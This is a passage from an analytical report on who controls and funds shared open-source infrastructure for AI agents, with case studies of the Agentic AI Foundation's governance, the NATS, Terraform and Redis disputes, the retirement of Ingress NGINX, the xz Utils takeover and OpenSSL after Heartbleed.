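| 9 (with Block) | More than half | 5 | 5 | Can pass or block | Can do neither |
| 9 (with Block) | Two-thirds | 6 | 4 | Can block only | Can block only |

No company can pass or block a decision alone under either rule, but low attendance could reduce the number of votes needed. If a quorum were four of the eight directors and a majority of those present was enough, three directors could pass a decision at a meeting that only four attended.

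The power to block proposals matters more here than the power to pass them, because oversight stays light if the board does nothing. Most agents now face few shared controls, and somebody has to write and pay for any new one. The five sellers can block a proposal in every row of the table, so a two-thirds rule, which seems to protect minorities, would also protect companies that prefer things as they are.

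### Does paying buy seats?

Nalley describes the board's job as keeping important AI technologies out of "the proprietary control of a few companies". A critic can answer that a few companies have bought control of the foundation instead. This argument has three premises: companies get seats by paying, the seats let them control decisions, and the decisions favour the companies that paid.

Paying buys seats, but not in proportion to the amount paid. The eight Platinum members pay $350,000 each, or $2.8 million a year in total, for eight seats. Eighteen companies were Gold members at the launch, another 18 joined in February 2026 and seven more in October. If all 43 stayed and paid the standard $200,000, they would contribute $8.6 million, about three times the Platinum total, and share one seat. A company that wants its own guaranteed seat today can't buy one, because the Platinum tier is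 full.

So the seats went to rich companies that joined early. Membership tier can also affect who holds office. At a sister body, the LF AI & Data Foundation (2024), representatives of ordinary members may sit on the board, but only top-tier members may provide its chair or treasurer. The Agentic AI Foundation lets Platinum members nominate people for its offices, and its chair and treasurer both work for Platinum members.

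Large funders have a respectable case for being given seats. In the Linux Foundation's annual report, Ruff acknowledges the contributions of independent developers but argues that "it's the enterprises that carry the most water". A company that pays engineers to work on a shared project has a good reason to want some control over the project's budget. That reasoning supports giving funders a voice more than it supports leaving customers with a fraction of one vote, especially when some customers, such as JPMorgan Chase and American Express, pay $200,000 a year.

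### Do seats buy decisions?

An April 2026 version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page advertised influence over the budget and new projects among the benefits of Platinum membership, its top tier, along with "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions". The current terms use the milder phrase "direct input" but still guarantee Platinum companies a seat.

The board's powers are limited, however. When Anthropic donated MCP, the project's maintainers wrote in Model Context Protocol (2025) that the governing board would decide on strategic investments, the budget, the recruitment of members and the approval of new projects, while each project would keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily operations. Anthropic likewise promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that MCP's governance would stay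 the same. Under this arrangement, the board could refuse to pay for a security review of MCP, but it could not order the maintainers to remove a security requirement from the standard.

Those maintainers have three ranks, described here from lowest to highest. Ordinary maintainers look after particular components, such as a software development kit. Core Maintainers direct the protocol as a whole, meet every two weeks and can overrule an ordinary maintainer by majority vote. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove Core Maintainers, according to the Model Context Protocol's governance proposal. The protocol's guide for contributors describes Lead Maintainer as a founding role, held for life, that nobody can reach through ordinary promotion.

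The Model Context Protocol's original Lead Maintainers were Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra. The early rules did not cover what would happen if either left, so contributors proposed a succession process. In April 2026 Den Delimarsky became a Lead Maintainer alongside Soria Parra, who announced the change in Model Context Protocol (2026). Like Soria Parra, Delimarsky works for Anthropic, according to *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026), a report on the little-known news site Builder Daily.

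Two employees of Anthropic, which sells agents, therefore hold the vetoes over MCP. Even if every Core Maintainer agreed that MCP servers must keep a record of each refused request, either Soria Parra or Delimarsky could stop the change. This influence did not come from the $350,000 Anthropic paid, and Anthropic would keep it even if it gave up its board seat.

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, a maintainer's position belongs to the person, not the employer, and has no term limit. If Soria Parra left Anthropic for Google, he would keep his veto. But an employer pays an engineer's salary and sets their priorities, and the engineer may sincerely come to see the company's needs as the protocol's. The arrangement would be more reassuring if the two Lead Maintainers worked for different companies.

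The Core Maintainers are more mixed and include Clare Liguori of AWS, who joined in April, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who also sits on the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board. Liguori's appointment, which Builder Daily called a meaningful sign of neutrality, makes MCP less dependent on Anthropic. But AWS also sells agents, so the appointment gives a role to a competitor, not to the people whom oversight would protect.

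A paid board seat gives a company a say in decisions about money and membership, but employing the people who write MCP's text is the more important way to control it. The board influences oversight mostly through what it chooses to admit and fund. For example, it could leave a shared revocation test unfunded without ever recording a formal decision against revocation.

### Do the decisions favour those who paid?

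The critic has the least evidence on this point. The Agentic AI Foundation's early choices do not show one company using it against the others. It hosts Google's A2A alongside Anthropic's MCP. It also hosts two open-source gateways with overlapping functions, agentgateway and Agent Router, which a board determined to protect one product would be unlikely to do.

Nalley cites MCP Apps as an early success. This extension lets a tool display a form or chart inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's software kit and a community project called MCP-UI. ChatGPT, Claude, Block's agent goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor all adopted it, so developers no longer have to write a separate version of a tool for each. This benefited both the companies that pay for the foundation and everyone who builds tools for them.

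But MCP Apps is an easy case, because it makes agents more useful without making anyone's product less profitable. A better test would be a proposal that helped users but cost the sellers money. The foundation's working groups, which send their proposals to the governing board and the Technical Committee, could produce one. In February 2026 there were seven, including groups on identity and trust, security and privacy, and tracing agents' actions. The identity group's responsibilities include keeping a human involved when agents act on their own, which could lead to a costly requirement or only to a vague recommendation.

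Outsiders can follow part of this process, because anyone may watch the Technical Committee's meetings, held every two weeks, or the recordings. Governing boards tend to be less open. At FINOS, another Linux Foundation directed fund, this one for the financial industry, board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise. If the Agentic AI Foundation does the same, customers may never learn that the board turned down a safeguard, let alone which companies voted against it. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that no case of favouritism is known after one year.

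### When rivals check one another

The best argument for the board is that its members are competitors. They divide the main offices, with AWS as chair, Google as treasurer, and Anthropic and Microsoft leading the Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee. If Anthropic asked for money to develop a login method that worked best with its own Claude models, it would need votes from at least four other directors under a simple majority of the eight seats. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse. A company that still felt cheated could fork the code, though that has its own drawbacks.

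Rivalry between the companies is a real check, but it is less complete than it looks, because Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. More importantly, competition protects users only when a proposal would help one seller at the expense of another, not when all the sellers stand to lose.

Suppose the foundation considered a shared service that would let an independent body revoke any company's agents within an hour of a serious fault, such as a run of duplicate payments. Each of the five sellers expects the service to cost it $10 million a year in lost sales and extra support, or $50 million in total. The firms that use agents expect to save $80 million between them, so the service would be worth having. But every seller would lose money, so each has its own reason to vote no, even if they never discuss it.

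Sellers are likely to support some kinds of oversight. Nalley describes a weakness in MCP: clients connect to servers they have never dealt with, which gives an attacker the chance to trick a user into granting access. MCP's maintainers are working on better ways to identify clients and to test that software follows the rules. Sellers have good commercial reasons to support this work, because a bank won't buy agents it can't secure. Their shared reluctance is probably strongest where oversight would let an outsider stop their products or publicise their failures. Some large sellers might even welcome expensive rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford, which would be another kind of capture.

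Many of the companies that would gain most from strict oversight already belong to the foundation. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said in October that members such as banks and philanthropies were asking, about agents, "who is accountable when one acts on their behalf". But the banks among the Gold members share Shopify's vote with technology companies that sell agents, such as IBM and Salesforce.

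Adding seats for customers and public bodies would help, depending on the voting rule. If a nine-seat board added four such seats, the five sellers would hold 5 of 13, or 38%. Under a simple majority, the other eight directors could then approve the revocation service without them. Under a two-thirds rule, approval would take nine votes, so the sellers could still block it. The new seats would also need protection from the board. Otherwise it could abolish them as easily as the Linux Foundation's board ended the election of directors by individuals in 2016.

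## What happens when a donated project loses its maintainers or its donor wants it back?

A foundation can give a project a board and a budget, and it can also hold the project's name, web address and the account that stores its code. Those assets matter most when the donor wants the project back or the maintainers leave. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts cloud software, faced both problems in 2025. It stopped a donor from taking back one project but could not find anyone to maintain another.

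CNCF's best-known project is Kubernetes, which starts, stops and connects programs across many machines. Projects can move through three levels: sandbox (for early work), incubating and graduated. A Technical Oversight Committee votes on promotions. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that checks whether a request is allowed, entered the sandbox in April 2018, moved to incubating a year later and graduated in February 2021. To graduate, it had to earn a badge for good development practices, complete security audits, fix the faults they found, define its own governance and adopt a code of conduct, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation announces Open Policy Agent graduation* (2021). Help Net Security's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation announces graduation of Open Policy Agent* reported that OPA had about 90 contributors from some 30 organisations, and that its maintainers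 came from Google, Microsoft, VMware and Styra, the company that created it.

Graduation is therefore good evidence of a project's health at the time, but it doesn't oblige any company to keep supplying engineers. CNCF can archive a project that declines. It archived 13 in 2025, the same as the number of graduation applications it handled, according to an unofficial tally, the *CNCF Project Moving Levels Status Report*.

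### The dispute over NATS

NATS is software that carries messages between programs, such as a shipping request from a shop's payment system to its warehouse. Derek Collison created it around 2010, and his company, Synadia, donated it to CNCF in 2018.

CNCF's charter requires donors to transfer a project's trademarks to the Linux Foundation. CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025) says that Collison promised in writing to do so, but a dispute with Major League Baseball delayed the transfer, because "Nats" is also the nickname of the Washington Nationals. CNCF paid for lawyers and gave Synadia two options: rename the open-source project and keep "NATS" as a commercial brand, or settle with the league and then hand over the trademarks. Synadia chose to settle. CNCF reimbursed it $10,000 for registration costs, but Synadia never completed the transfer.

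This hardly mattered until spring 2025, when maintainers linked to Synadia voted in private to leave CNCF. They planned to put the NATS server under the Business Source License, which lets anyone read the code but restricts commercial use for a period, often up to four years, before an open licence takes over. Synadia would keep the trademarks. It also wanted the nats.io web address and sole control of the project's account on GitHub, the site that stores its code. Synadia's lawyers gave CNCF two weeks to hand over the address and the code repository, and argued that CNCF's policies were too vague to enforce.

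CNCF refused. It told Synadia it could stop contributing, or fork the code and sell the result under another name, and it appealed for new maintainers. According to *Is a split imminent?*, an opinion piece in heise online, the Linux Foundation decided on 23 April to ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel Synadia's registrations.

Two days later, Collison (2025) replied in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io* that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97% of the contributions to the NATS server. He complained that as the software became more stable and better documented, some organisations had stopped paying for it while still relying on it for critical work. He also denied that Synadia had ever considered relicensing all of the code and promised that one version of the server would stay open.

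CNCF pointed out that more than 700 other organisations had contributed to NATS, while Collison noted that the most active contributor from outside the two companies ranked 22nd. They can both be right, because hundreds of outsiders can each send a small fix while one company pays for nearly all the difficult work. So Synadia had good grounds for saying that it had built NATS, but much weaker grounds for taking it back, since it had given the project away and accepted seven years of help, including two security audits that cost CNCF over $90,000.

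The dispute ended quickly. Collison told the news site Runtime that the company would give up the trademark because of "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness" (*How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*). CNCF (2025) announced the terms on 1 May. Synadia would assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation, CNCF would keep the web address and the code repositories, and NATS would stay under the open Apache 2.0 licence. If Synadia made a proprietary fork of the server, it would have to give the fork a new name.

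Synadia stayed, and Collison wrote in *Synadia and the NATS project* (2025) that the company would earn its money from products built around NATS, including a security gateway. The project released version 2.14 in 2026, according to Synadia's *NATS Monthly* (2026).

### Why the trademark mattered more than the code

The Apache licence allowed Synadia to copy NATS, add features and sell the result on its own terms without CNCF's permission. The licence did not give Synadia the NATS name or the addresses from which users downloaded the software.

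Suppose 5,000 firms have set their machines to download NATS updates from the project's usual address. If Synadia controlled that address and the NATS name, the firms would receive the relicensed version unless they noticed the change and acted to avoid it. Synadia would have to persuade each firm to switch if it launched the same code under a new name. Most customers do nothing in either case, so whoever holds the name and address keeps most of them.

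CNCF made a mistake by accepting NATS without first getting the trademarks. But it already controlled the web address and the GitHub account, so Synadia had to ask for them back. The two sides settled before the trademark office could rule, so the case doesn't establish that CNCF's charter would have held up against a determined donor. In his own account, Collison gives a lot of weight to how customers and partners reacted, and a less popular project might not have had that protection.

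CNCF's victory would also have been worth much less if Synadia had left, because the foundation would have owned a well-known name and a server whose main authors all worked for someone else.

### Terraform and Redis

If Synadia had never donated NATS, it could have changed the licence without asking anyone, at least for the code it owned. HashiCorp and Redis both did this with popular software they owned. HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and networks from a written description, and Redis's database, also called Redis, keeps data in memory so that programs can reach it quickly. Both companies had paid to develop their code and objected to competitors selling services based on it.

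| | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|
| Licence change | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Old licence | Mozilla Public License (open) | BSD (open) |
| New licence | Business Source License | A choice of two licences that restrict competing services |
| Fork | OpenTofu | Valkey |
| Early backers | Gruntwork, Spacelift, Harness, env0 and Scalr | AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap |
| Home of the fork | Linux Foundation, then CNCF from April 2025 | Linux Foundation |
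| First stable release | January 2024 | April 2024 |

The new licences applied only to later versions, so anyone could legally fork the last open one, but the forks also needed people and money. OpenTofu's backers sold products that worked with Terraform, and the new licence threatened their businesses, so they pledged the equivalent of 18 full-time developers for at least five years. Valkey had an even better start because some of its leaders had worked on Redis for years, including Madelyn Olson of AWS, who had been a core maintainer. The cloud companies behind Valkey sold Redis as a hosted service, so they could offer the fork to their existing customers.

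Both forks were also easy to adopt. OpenTofu could read existing Terraform files, and Valkey worked with programs written for Redis. The Linux Foundation hosted both, which reassured users that one of the backers wouldn't repeat the licence change. Heinan Cabouly, who leads an engineering team at a medical device company, told TechTarget that before switching from Terraform, his company asked OpenTofu who its backers were and what they planned. He wanted to avoid being "left in the wild again", according to TechTarget's *CNCF Ingress Nginx retirement could leave some users at risk*.

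Redis added an open licence as an option in May 2025, a little over a year after the Valkey fork began, but HashiCorp kept its restrictions even after IBM bought the company. A fork can therefore help users even if the original owner doesn't change course. In both cases, large or well-funded companies stood to lose business if nobody acted. Software that is just as important to its users but makes little money for anyone may not attract a similar effort.

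### Ingress NGINX runs out of maintainers

Ingress NGINX is an example of that kind of software. It directs incoming web traffic to the right program inside a Kubernetes system, and many firms also use it to apply security rules to that traffic. It was part of Kubernetes, which had graduated in 2018, so its position was about as secure as a foundation can make it.

According to internal research by the monitoring company Datadog, about half of all cloud native environments relied on Ingress NGINX. For years only one or two people developed it, in the evenings and at weekends. In 2024 they announced that they would wind it down and build a replacement, InGate, but hardly anybody offered to help with either. Kubernetes announced in *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (November 2025) that support would end in March 2026 and that InGate would close too.

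James Strong, one of the maintainers, announced the final releases of Ingress-nginx on 13 March (Strong 2026, *Ingress-nginx final releases*). The releases included a fix for a newly found security flaw, but the maintainers would not fix any found later.

Cabouly blamed the large cloud companies, which had charged customers for services built on the software while its maintainers worked unpaid. The problem extends beyond this project, and CNCF's answer to TechTarget shows that a foundation may be able to do little about it. Its chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, said that neither CNCF's governing board nor its Technical Oversight Committee directly manages projects. CNCF publishes data on their health and leaves others to judge what to do. This separation stops paying members from dictating a project's code, but it also means that no one at the foundation has to find a replacement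 when a maintainer burns out.

In a joint statement, *Ingress NGINX* (2026), Kubernetes' steering and security committees argued that by January 2026 money would have come too late, because old design choices had made the software impossible to keep safe "even if resources did materialize". One such choice let users insert their own pieces of configuration, which an attacker could exploit. The committees had an interest in presenting the closure as unavoidable, but their argument is plausible, since repairing the design would have broken many of the set-ups that depended on it. Their argument doesn't excuse the earlier neglect, because a few paid engineers might have gradually replaced the risky features years before they became so hard to remove.

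The foundation did retire the project in an orderly way. Users had four months' notice, the old files stayed available, and the Kubernetes security committee offered to keep issuing official reference numbers for faults in the code. Four months was too short for some users. None of the alternatives was a direct replacement, and Cabouly, whose systems must satisfy medical regulators in the US and Europe, expected the move to take about nine months.

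Other companies filled part of the gap. Chainguard, a security company, forked the project and offers patched versions to those who contact it, but does not plan to add features (*Fork Yeah*). Microsoft promised customers of its own Kubernetes service critical security patches until November 2026 (*Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on*, 2025). These stopgaps are useful, but only to users who have the right supplier or know they need help.

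That November, researchers disclosed a group of critical faults in NGINX, the web server on which Ingress NGINX is built. Arghire (2026), in *F5 Patches Critical NGINX2Root Flaws as PoC Exploits Go Public*, reported that an attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in. F5, the company behind NGINX, released fixes, but an ordinary NGINX update does not patch Ingress NGINX. Martin Ehrnst, a Norwegian consultant who has moved several firms off the retired Ingress NGINX, advised those still using it to switch off one of its web protocols at once. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Kritiske Nginx-hull kan slippe hackere inn i Kubernetes*, quotes him as believing that the number of undetected cases is very large.

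A shared gateway for AI agents could decay in the same way. If it lost its maintainers, it would keep approving and refusing invoices as before, so the furniture maker would have no reason to suspect anything until an attacker got in. An outage would be obvious, because payments would stop or go through unchecked.

### Open Policy Agent's creators move to Apple

OPA is even closer to the systems that oversee agents, because a gateway could use it as the policy decision point that checks the furniture maker's payments. Goldman Sachs and Netflix use OPA, and 485 people had contributed to it by 2025, according to heise online's *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent*.

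On 20 August 2025, the creators of Open Policy Agent (OPA) announced that they and many of their colleagues at Styra had joined Apple, which uses OPA to control access to its cloud services. Apple hired them without buying Styra, according to Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open*. The creators said that OPA's licence, governance and list of maintainers would stay the same, though some maintainers now had a different employer. They also began the process of donating several Styra tools to CNCF, including the company's commercial edition of OPA.

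Because CNCF owned the project, Apple could not acquire the name or close the code by hiring the team. The voting rules also offered some protection. Under an older version of Open Policy Agent's governance document, each employer has one vote, however many maintainers it employs, and so does each unaffiliated maintainer. Appointing or removing a maintainer takes two-thirds of these votes. With the four employers represented at OPA's graduation, that means three votes. Apple would have inherited Styra's single vote and needed two other organisations to agree. MCP has no comparable safeguard, since two employees of one company can each veto any change.

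But organisations can share votes on a project without sharing knowledge of its code. An older list of Open Policy Agent (OPA) maintainers shows that people from Google, Microsoft and VMware maintained Gatekeeper, which applies OPA's rules inside Kubernetes, while Ash Narkar of Styra maintained the engine itself. If Apple moved its new staff to other work, the remaining organisations would have the votes to appoint successors but might struggle to find anyone who knew the engine well.

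So far that hasn't happened. The team promised monthly releases and has roughly kept that pace, taking OPA from version 1.13.2 in February 2026 (openSUSE's *File opa.changes of Package opa*) to 1.18.2 by July (NewReleases' *github open-policy-agent/opa v1.18.2*). The releases show that the project is still maintained, but not whose needs now come first. Styra made money by helping other companies use OPA, so it had a reason to care about their problems, whereas Apple mainly needs OPA to work for Apple. Dissatisfied firms could switch to Cedar, a rival from AWS that has joined CNCF's sandbox, according to Last Week in Cloud Native, but they would have to rewrite their rules in another language.

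### The takeover of xz Utils

Accepting the wrong maintainer can be more dangerous than losing one. xz Utils is a set of file compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The next year, other unfamiliar accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was an unpaid hobby project.

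Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins on a test machine were about half a second too slow. The bad versions had reached some test editions of Linux but few ordinary users. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The complaining accounts were probably part of the same operation, since they appeared when pressure on Collin was useful and then vanished.

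Jia Tan compromised the project by exploiting a tired maintainer over about two years of patient work, without having to buy a company, win a board seat or break a licence. The right to fork didn't protect users because they didn't know they had a reason to use it.

xz Utils did not belong to a foundation, and it is tempting to conclude that one would have saved it. Rules like OPA's might have helped, because they require votes from at least two organisations before anyone can add a change to the code. But such rules need a second qualified person who reads the change carefully. Ingress NGINX belonged to CNCF and often had only one. A foundation could have helped Collin more by paying a trusted colleague to share the work than by taking over his trademark.

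### How far the right to fork protects users

Open-source developers often treat the right to fork as the final safeguard against capture, and OpenTofu and Valkey show that people can use it in practice. But leaving a project is difficult, and the owner can take advantage of that.

Suppose a company gains control of a gateway's code and begins to favour its own agents, and 1,000 firms want to leave. Maintaining a fork would take two engineers, who together cost £200,000 a year, and each firm would also spend £1,000 on moving. Each firm would pay £1,200 in the first year if all 1,000 moved, or £3,000 if only 100 did. The company could therefore do up to £1,200 of harm a year to each firm before leaving would save the firm money in the first year, or up to £3,000 if the firms expected only 100 to move.

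This example assumes that each firm runs its own copy of the gateway. A shared service is much harder to leave, as OpenTofu's backers found. HashiCorp also ran the public registry where Terraform looked for add-ons. Soon after the licence change, it changed the registry's terms to allow use of the contents only with Terraform, so OpenTofu had to build its own registry. This took only months because most of the add-ons had open licences and were stored publicly on GitHub, so the new registry mainly had to list where to find them.

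A registry of agents' identities would be harder to replace. Although anyone may copy the Agent Name Service's code, for example, a group that forked it would start with an empty registry. The group could probably copy the old entries from the public log, but they would soon be out of date. If the original registry revoked the timber supplier's agent at noon, a copy made at eleven would still list that agent as valid. The group would also need its own signing keys, and banks would have little reason to trust those keys while most agents remained in the old registry.

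The difficulty of replacing an oversight layer with a fork is partly desirable, because the companies it restrains can fork it too. If a gateway's maintainers required a record of every refused payment, a seller of agents could publish a version without that requirement. The rule would remain effective only if banks refused to deal with agents that used the weaker version. An overseer is hard to evade when others recognize only the original, but this also makes it hard to replace if it is bad.

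Owning the specification, the code and even the trademark would therefore give a foundation only limited protection for such a service. In the NATS dispute, CNCF already held the web address and the code repositories, so Synadia had to ask for them. GoDaddy holds the address of the Agent Name Service's live registry and its log. If GoDaddy had a dispute with the Linux Foundation, the foundation could keep developing the standard, but it would have to ask GoDaddy for the registry.

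## What did Heartbleed show about paying for shared security software?

Ingress NGINX and xz Utils both came to depend on one or two overworked volunteers. OpenSSL was in a similar position in 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed exposed a large part of the web. The project then received funding, so comparing it before and after offers a rare test of what paying for upkeep achieves.

OpenSSL is a library, ready-made code that programmers build into other software. It implements Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts the connection to any website whose address begins with "https". The furniture maker's agent would rely on TLS to keep anyone from reading an invoice on its way to a gateway. Each website that uses OpenSSL runs its own copy, so the developers can publish a repair but cannot install it.

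### How the bug worked

TLS has an optional feature called heartbeat, which lets either side check that the other is still connected. A heartbeat message has one byte for its type, two for the length of its contents, then the contents, then at least 16 bytes of padding. The receiver sends the same contents back.

OpenSSL's code never compared the stated length of a message with its real length. An attacker could send five bytes and claim to have sent 65,535, the largest number that two bytes can hold. The server would return the five bytes followed by whatever came next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes. That memory could include passwords or the private key that proves a website's identity.

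The repaired code adds up the parts of a message, using the stated length of its contents, and discards the message if the total is greater than the number of bytes received. A message with five bytes of contents is 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes long, while one with 65,535 bytes of contents would be 65,554 bytes long.

OpenSSL released the faulty feature in March 2012 and disclosed the bug on 7 April 2014. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. They checked traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks before the disclosure, but attempts began within a day of it and came from almost 700 sources.

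Some large companies knew about the bug before the public did. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March, and Google repaired its own servers that day but did not tell OpenSSL until 1 April. Cloudflare and Akamai were also warned privately, while Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu Linux learned of the bug when everyone else did. The top 100 sites were all safe within 48 hours of the public disclosure, but 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later.

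### One developer and $2,000 a year

Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL as president of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, described the project's finances in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014), within days of the disclosure. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, enough for eight hours of a developer's time at the $250 an hour the foundation charged for contract work. That contract work brought in most of the foundation's revenue, which had never reached $1 million in any of its five years.

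Stephen Henson was the only member of the team without an outside job, and he lived largely on contract work. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, counts no full-time developers. Marquess wanted the project to have at least six.

OpenSSL had enough customers but too little money for upkeep. Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. With few exceptions, the contracts paid for particular results and not for reviewing or tidying the code. The US Department of Defense had spent substantial sums over a decade on certifying OpenSSL under FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic software. Marquess thought this work did nothing for the library's general quality and took scarce developers away from improving it. More revenue from the same customers might therefore not have fixed the shortage of money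 for upkeep.

After Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about 200 donations in a week, mostly of $5 or $10, for a total of roughly $9,000. Marquess was grateful but argued that the companies and governments that used OpenSSL heavily should pay for it.

### From emergency money to support contracts

On 24 April the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), a fund for neglected open-source projects that many people relied on. It had raised $5.4 million by the end of May, according to eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014). The Linux Foundation (2014) named 17 backers, including Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft. The backers sat on the steering committee, which chose projects with help from an advisory board of outside experts. The fund did not disclose how much each project received.

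CII paid two developers to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years and commissioned a security audit of it. Donations paid for two more developers. CII also supported the team's first in-person meeting, in late 2014, where members drafted policies on releases, security and coding style.

OpenSSL wrote in August 2023 that it had always known this funding would be "a short-term interim measure". It had tried charging to develop particular features, but the income was unreliable. Its eight corporate sponsors helped pay for equipment but didn't give enough, or steadily enough, to hire anyone. Ericson (2025), who manages communities for the OpenSSL Foundation, wrote in *Using Conway's Law for good* that "the problem remained" of how to keep people with the necessary expertise.

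Support contracts have been OpenSSL's main source of income since 2020. Customers buy technical help, fixes for old versions that the project no longer maintains for the public, or the right to use OpenSSL's FIPS certificate under their own brand. In August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight full-time consultants, who covered management and administration as well as engineering.

The OpenSSL project has since reorganised into two bodies with the same mission. The OpenSSL Foundation relies on donations and focuses on non-commercial users, while the OpenSSL Corporation serves businesses, according to the funding-directory entry *OpenSSL Software Foundation* (2026). The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reported that it almost broke even in 2025, with no donations and all its revenue from support contracts. Its staff nearly doubled to 21, and 86% of customers renewed.

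The project has made a remarkable recovery in staff numbers. CII deserves credit for keeping developers at work while the project looked for a business model, but contracts have supported a larger team than CII did.

### Why firms let others pay

The companies that used OpenSSL could afford to help maintain it, and a serious bug would have cost many of them far more than upkeep. An example with invented figures shows why they might still have paid nothing.

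Suppose 1,000 firms use the same library, and spending $2 million a year on its upkeep spares each firm an expected annual loss of $10,000. Together they save $10 million, five times the cost. If the firms split the cost equally, each pays $2,000 and is $8,000 better off. But firms that pay nothing also benefit from the repairs. The table shows one firm's annual gain or loss compared with no upkeep.

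| | The firm pays $2,000 | The firm pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The others pay enough for the upkeep | Gains $8,000 | Gains $10,000 |
| Nobody else pays | Loses $2,000 | Gains nothing |

Whatever the others do, the firm is $2,000 better off if it pays nothing. If one firm drops out, the other 999 can cover the gap for about $2 more each. But if every firm reasons this way, no one maintains the library and each firm loses the $8,000.

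A smaller group of firms could pay for everyone. If more than 200 firms split the $2 million bill equally, each would pay less than its $10,000 benefit. For example, 250 firms could pay $8,000 each and still gain $2,000 each, but every one of them would rather be among the 750 that pay nothing. A very large firm that expected to lose $3 million from a bad bug, however, would pay the whole $2 million itself. CII came closer to this case because it relied on a few very large users.

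Large companies may fail to pay for shared software for a simpler reason than free-riding. If they don't know they rely on it, they can't be counting on others to pay for it. Poul-Henning Kamp, a programmer who lives partly on payments from users of his web software Varnish, described this problem in *Quality Software Costs Money* (2014). Only one of the big corporations that depended on Varnish had contributed, while smaller companies had. Kamp thought that managers in small companies were more likely to know which free software they used, and that in large companies the request for money never reached anyone who could approve it.

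Support contracts work for both kinds of firm because customers get something that non-payers don't, and purchasing departments know how to buy it. In 2014, OpenSSL's contracts started at $20,000 a year (Millman, *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*). In the example, 100 contracts at that price would bring in $2 million. If serving the customers took half the revenue, the project would need 200 contracts to have $2 million left for upkeep. The other 800 firms would still pay nothing, but the customers would have little reason to resent them, since each had bought something worth its price.

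### Did a lack of money cause Heartbleed?

A lack of money does not fully explain how the Heartbleed bug got into OpenSSL, though Kamp blamed it and thought it was "painfully obvious that nobody was paying attention" to the code. According to Marquess, the programmer who introduced the bug had a good record and had helped to write the heartbeat specification, and the OpenSSL team reviewed the code before accepting it. Governments and multinational companies then used it for two years without reporting the fault, and Google could easily have afforded to check the code in 2012.

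A shortage of paid staff better explains why the project was so poorly equipped to catch mistakes. By April 2014, nearly 1,500 reported problems had piled up. The project's own plan that June listed a lack of code review among its faults, so the review that Marquess described was probably rare or not very thorough. From July, a core team member had to approve every change, and from 2017 two people had to. Writing these rules needed no funding, but they only work if reviewers have time to follow them.

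The complexity of OpenSSL's code also played a part. Before the clean-up of February 2015, its most tangled parts had instructions nested 13 levels deep, which makes code hard to follow. The clean-up reduced this to seven, and the library shrank by about 11%. Heartbleed was a single missing comparison that an experienced reader could have understood at once, but the untidy code discouraged outsiders from reading or contributing at all. Walden counts 51 people who wrote changes in the 16 years before Heartbleed and 554 in the five and a half years after it.

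The strongest evidence that money helped is the number of flaws found after Heartbleed. OpenSSL disclosed 91 security flaws between 2014 and 2016, compared with about four a year before that, and 86 of them were in code written before Heartbleed. Monthly changes to the code rose from about 46 to 169. Walden concludes that a low number of known flaws can mean that nobody is looking.

OpenSSL received money and publicity at the same time, though, so a study of that one project can't separate their effects. CII's developers did much of the repair work, but outsiders with new tools also found flaws. In all 16 cases where OpenSSL recorded the tool or technique, it was fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. Nine of those came from Google's free testing service for open-source projects. The audit CII commissioned reported several potential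 bugs, but OpenSSL's list credits the audit team with only one flaw.

Reliance on a single library explains the scale of the damage but not the mistake. Durumeric and colleagues found that several other TLS libraries, including GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, did not have the bug, and neither did Microsoft's web server. If websites had been spread evenly over five libraries, a bug in one would have exposed about a fifth of them. But users, who were not paying for one library, would then have had five to maintain.

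Two groups responded to Heartbleed by forking OpenSSL. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system started LibreSSL to improve security and code quality, and Google started BoringSSL for Android and Chrome. Both began by deleting old encryption methods and support for unusual computers. OpenBSD is a volunteer project with little money, so LibreSSL is evidence that skilled people could clean up the code without a large budget once they decided it mattered. But they decided this only after Heartbleed, although anyone could have read the code earlier.

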